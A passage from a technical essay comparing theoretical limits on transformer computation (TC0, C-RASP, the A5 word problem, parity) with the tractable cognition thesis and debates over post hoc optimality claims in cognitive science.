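| Sum of independent corrections | attention shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step on one Mess3 process | equally good predictions from a different attention pattern | the optimality claim |

Some results already count against the assumption about training. For example, ten-layer networks fell short on strings with 12 alternating runs. The ceiling in the second row is the hardest to refute, because a defender can always reply that the sequences were too short. That reply does not work for the communication bound or the sum of corrections, because both apply at a definite size.

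### The tractable cognition thesis

Cognitive scientists have been using complexity classes for longer, to restrict theories of the human mind. They often describe a mental capacity as a function from inputs to outputs, such as from beliefs to decisions. Iris van Rooij notes in her abstract for the University of Groningen's *Grolog/AI event* (2014) that behavioural data leave open which function it is. Theoretical constraints can therefore help narrow the choice.

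The dissertation *Tractable cognition* starts from the fact that minds are physical systems with limited time and space. According to the tractable cognition thesis, a function can describe a mental capacity only if such a system can feasibly compute it. Marcello Frixione argued for this kind of restriction in 2001. The usual version counts a function as feasible if an ordinary computer can compute it in polynomial time, which puts all mental capacities in P.

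van Rooij (2008) argued that this version may be too strict and exclude theories that are true. She proposed fixed-parameter tractability instead. A problem has this property if some method solves it in f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and k measures some other feature of the input. The function f may grow very fast. With 2^k × n steps, an input of size 1,000 takes about a million steps if k is 10, but more than 10^300 if k is 1,000. A mind could solve such a problem in everyday life if k stays small there.

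The choice of inputs matters in the same way for analogies, in which people match the structure of one situation to another's. In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues use analogy to examine what makes a model intractable. Many cognitive models are intractable if they must handle all possible inputs, but restricting the inputs can make them tractable.

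Word problems have a similar parameter, the number of steps that change the running product. A shallow circuit solves the A5 word problem if at most three steps do so, and He and colleagues note that the same construction works for any fixed number. A prediction about transformers therefore has to specify the inputs as well as the task, because everyday problems may contain few steps that depend on each other.

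The empirical evidence for the thesis is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews studies of how people learn categories, understand language and reason about other people. In several cases the fixed-parameter version of the thesis fits where the polynomial-time version fails. In one case of social reasoning, the problems people find harder are not the ones with higher complexity.

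Another objection concerns how a mind would come to have good shortcuts. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three proposals for making cognition tractable, one of which is resource rationality. All three assume that evolution supplied suitable methods. They argue that this assumption only moves the intractability to evolution, which would have had to find those methods.

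For transformers, training takes the place of evolution, and it can fail to find solutions that exist, as it does with parity. Transformers with two or four layers can compute parity, but without labels for the running parity, the networks trained by He and colleagues reached only 66% accuracy on 8-bit strings and did no better than guessing on longer ones.

In other respects, transformers are a better case for this kind of constraint than people are. Because engineers specified the transformer's design, it has been possible to prove that one pass stays within TC0. Nobody fully knows the mind's design, so the claim that it computes only tractable functions is still a hypothesis. TC0 is also, as far as anyone knows, a far smaller class than P, so it excludes more functions.

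### Constraints chosen after the fact

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment*, argued that models explaining human thinking from rational principles alone have too few constraints, because researchers make little use of evidence about mental processes and seldom measure the environment to which the behaviour is supposed to be adapted. A researcher who can freely choose assumptions about both can make almost any behaviour look optimal. *Post hoc rationalism in science*, a commentary on their paper, describes a wider tendency to call human judgements optimal after seeing the data.

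Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals*, agreed that Bayesian models should include constraints on mental processes. They rejected the division into "fundamentalist" and "enlightened" research, because work with constraints depends on the basic work without them. The A5 figures support this, since the lowest one-pass loss of 5.91 bits shows a penalty for shallow computation only when compared with the unconstrained Bayesian predictor's loss of zero.

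Jones and Love's complaint applies much less to transformers. Anyone with access to a model can look up its number of layers, vector length and number format before running any tests. In experiments with artificial tasks, researchers also know the environment exactly, because they wrote the program that generates the data. Outsiders lack this knowledge of the environment for commercial language models because they cannot inspect the training data.

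Even when the network is known, a researcher has some freedom in choosing the expressivity class. A model's number format is fixed, but the theorems describe how precision grows with input length, and a fixed format is compatible with more than one growth rate. A researcher could therefore cite AC0 when a network fails at parity and TC0 when it succeeds at majority. Committing to one class for all tasks prevents this, since neither AC0 nor TC0 fits both results. C-RASP with positions passed this sort of test on 25 tasks.

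The results on the tree of prerequisites show how tempting a free constraint can be. Liu and colleagues trained a separate four-layer transformer for each tree size, using random results for the bottom row. They compared these transformers with a small network that received only the share of topics the student had passed.

| Topics in the bottom row | Transformer | Network that sees only the share passed |
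|---|---|---|
| 27 | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| 81 | 75.8% | 75.7% |
| 243 | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| 729 | 68.4% | 68.3% |

Describing the transformer as the best predictor that uses only the total would match all four results to within 0.3 percentage points, but nothing in the architecture imposes that constraint. The transformers had position encodings, and training with extra labels for the smaller subtrees gave nearly perfect accuracy on trees with 27 and 81 topics. The constraint describes what the transformers learned from the final answers alone. Explaining the behaviour would require an independent reason why they learn to use only the total under that training.

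### One task, four layers

The constraints can be compared on a single network for the word problem of A5. The four-layer networks that He and colleagues trained to answer in one pass tracked about 30 moves but failed at 64 and 128.

The ceiling does not explain the collapse on 64 moves. If each sum takes five levels, the illustrative value used earlier, four layers translate into a circuit with 3 + 19 × 4 = 79 levels. A lookup table can multiply two moves in three levels, so this circuit can fit 26 rounds of pairing, enough for 2^26 moves, or about 67 million. For 64 moves it needs only 18 levels and fewer than 64³ gates. With 79 levels and a size exponent of 3, the ceiling is therefore exactly 1 at both 64 and 128 moves. He and colleagues describe the networks as collapsing to the ceiling, and the accuracy matches the ceiling's long-run value, but the circuit gap is zero at these lengths.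 The loss must come from the architecture gap, the training gap or both.

The communication bound sets no limit here either, at least if one cuts the sequence into consecutive stretches as in its proof, because each person can multiply the moves in their own stretch and send the result in only six bits. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* instead guarantees a length that transformers can handle, but for four layers that length is less than one move.

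C-RASP with positions excludes A5, and the proof needs no conjecture. Swapping two pairs of cups twice returns them to their original places. A sequence that contains only this swap and "do nothing" therefore leaves the cups in place exactly when the swap occurs an even number of times, so a program for A5 would also compute parity, which C-RASP with positions cannot do. The same argument excludes A4 × Z5 and Z60, where two turns of 30 minutes cancel. C-RASP therefore predicts that a network trained on short sequences will fail on much longer ones in all three groups, while the ceiling distinguishes A5 from the other two.

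Knowing only one move in a random sequence of two or more moves leaves all 60 products equally likely. Every correction in the sum of independent corrections is therefore zero, and the formula predicts guessing for all such sequences.

| Constraint | Prediction for four layers | Comparison with the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bayes-optimal) | perfect at every length | wrong at 64 and 128 moves |
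| Ceiling for circuits of this depth | no limit up to 67 million moves, then eventually 1/60 if the conjecture holds | not tested |
| Communication bound | no limit | not tested |
| Known construction | no guaranteed success | not tested |
| C-RASP with positions | failure beyond the training length | not tested, since each network had its own length |
| Sum of independent corrections | guessing from two moves onwards | wrong if extended to four layers |
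| One round of pairing per layer | 16 moves | about 30 moves |

The formula for independent corrections describes what a single attention layer gathers, so its failure only shows that it can't be extended unchanged to deeper networks. The last row is a rule of thumb, not a theorem. It gives 4, 16 and 256 moves for two, four and eight layers, but the networks tracked about 8, 30 and 110. The two smaller networks exceeded the rule, so it is not an upper limit. A plausible reason is that several attention heads can fetch several earlier results at once, which would let one layer combine more than two.

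The test still needs an upper limit on how many moves any four-layer transformer of this width can track. If that limit were 35, the networks would be close to their constrained optimum, and an optimality explanation based on depth would have passed a demanding test. If it were 10,000, nearly all of the failure would be a training gap. Testing networks with more layers would help describe the pattern, because at 16 layers the measured trend extrapolates to about 400 moves, while the pairing rule gives 65,536. But without a finite limit for the architecture, even a result of exactly 400 would not show whether the network was doing as well as it could.
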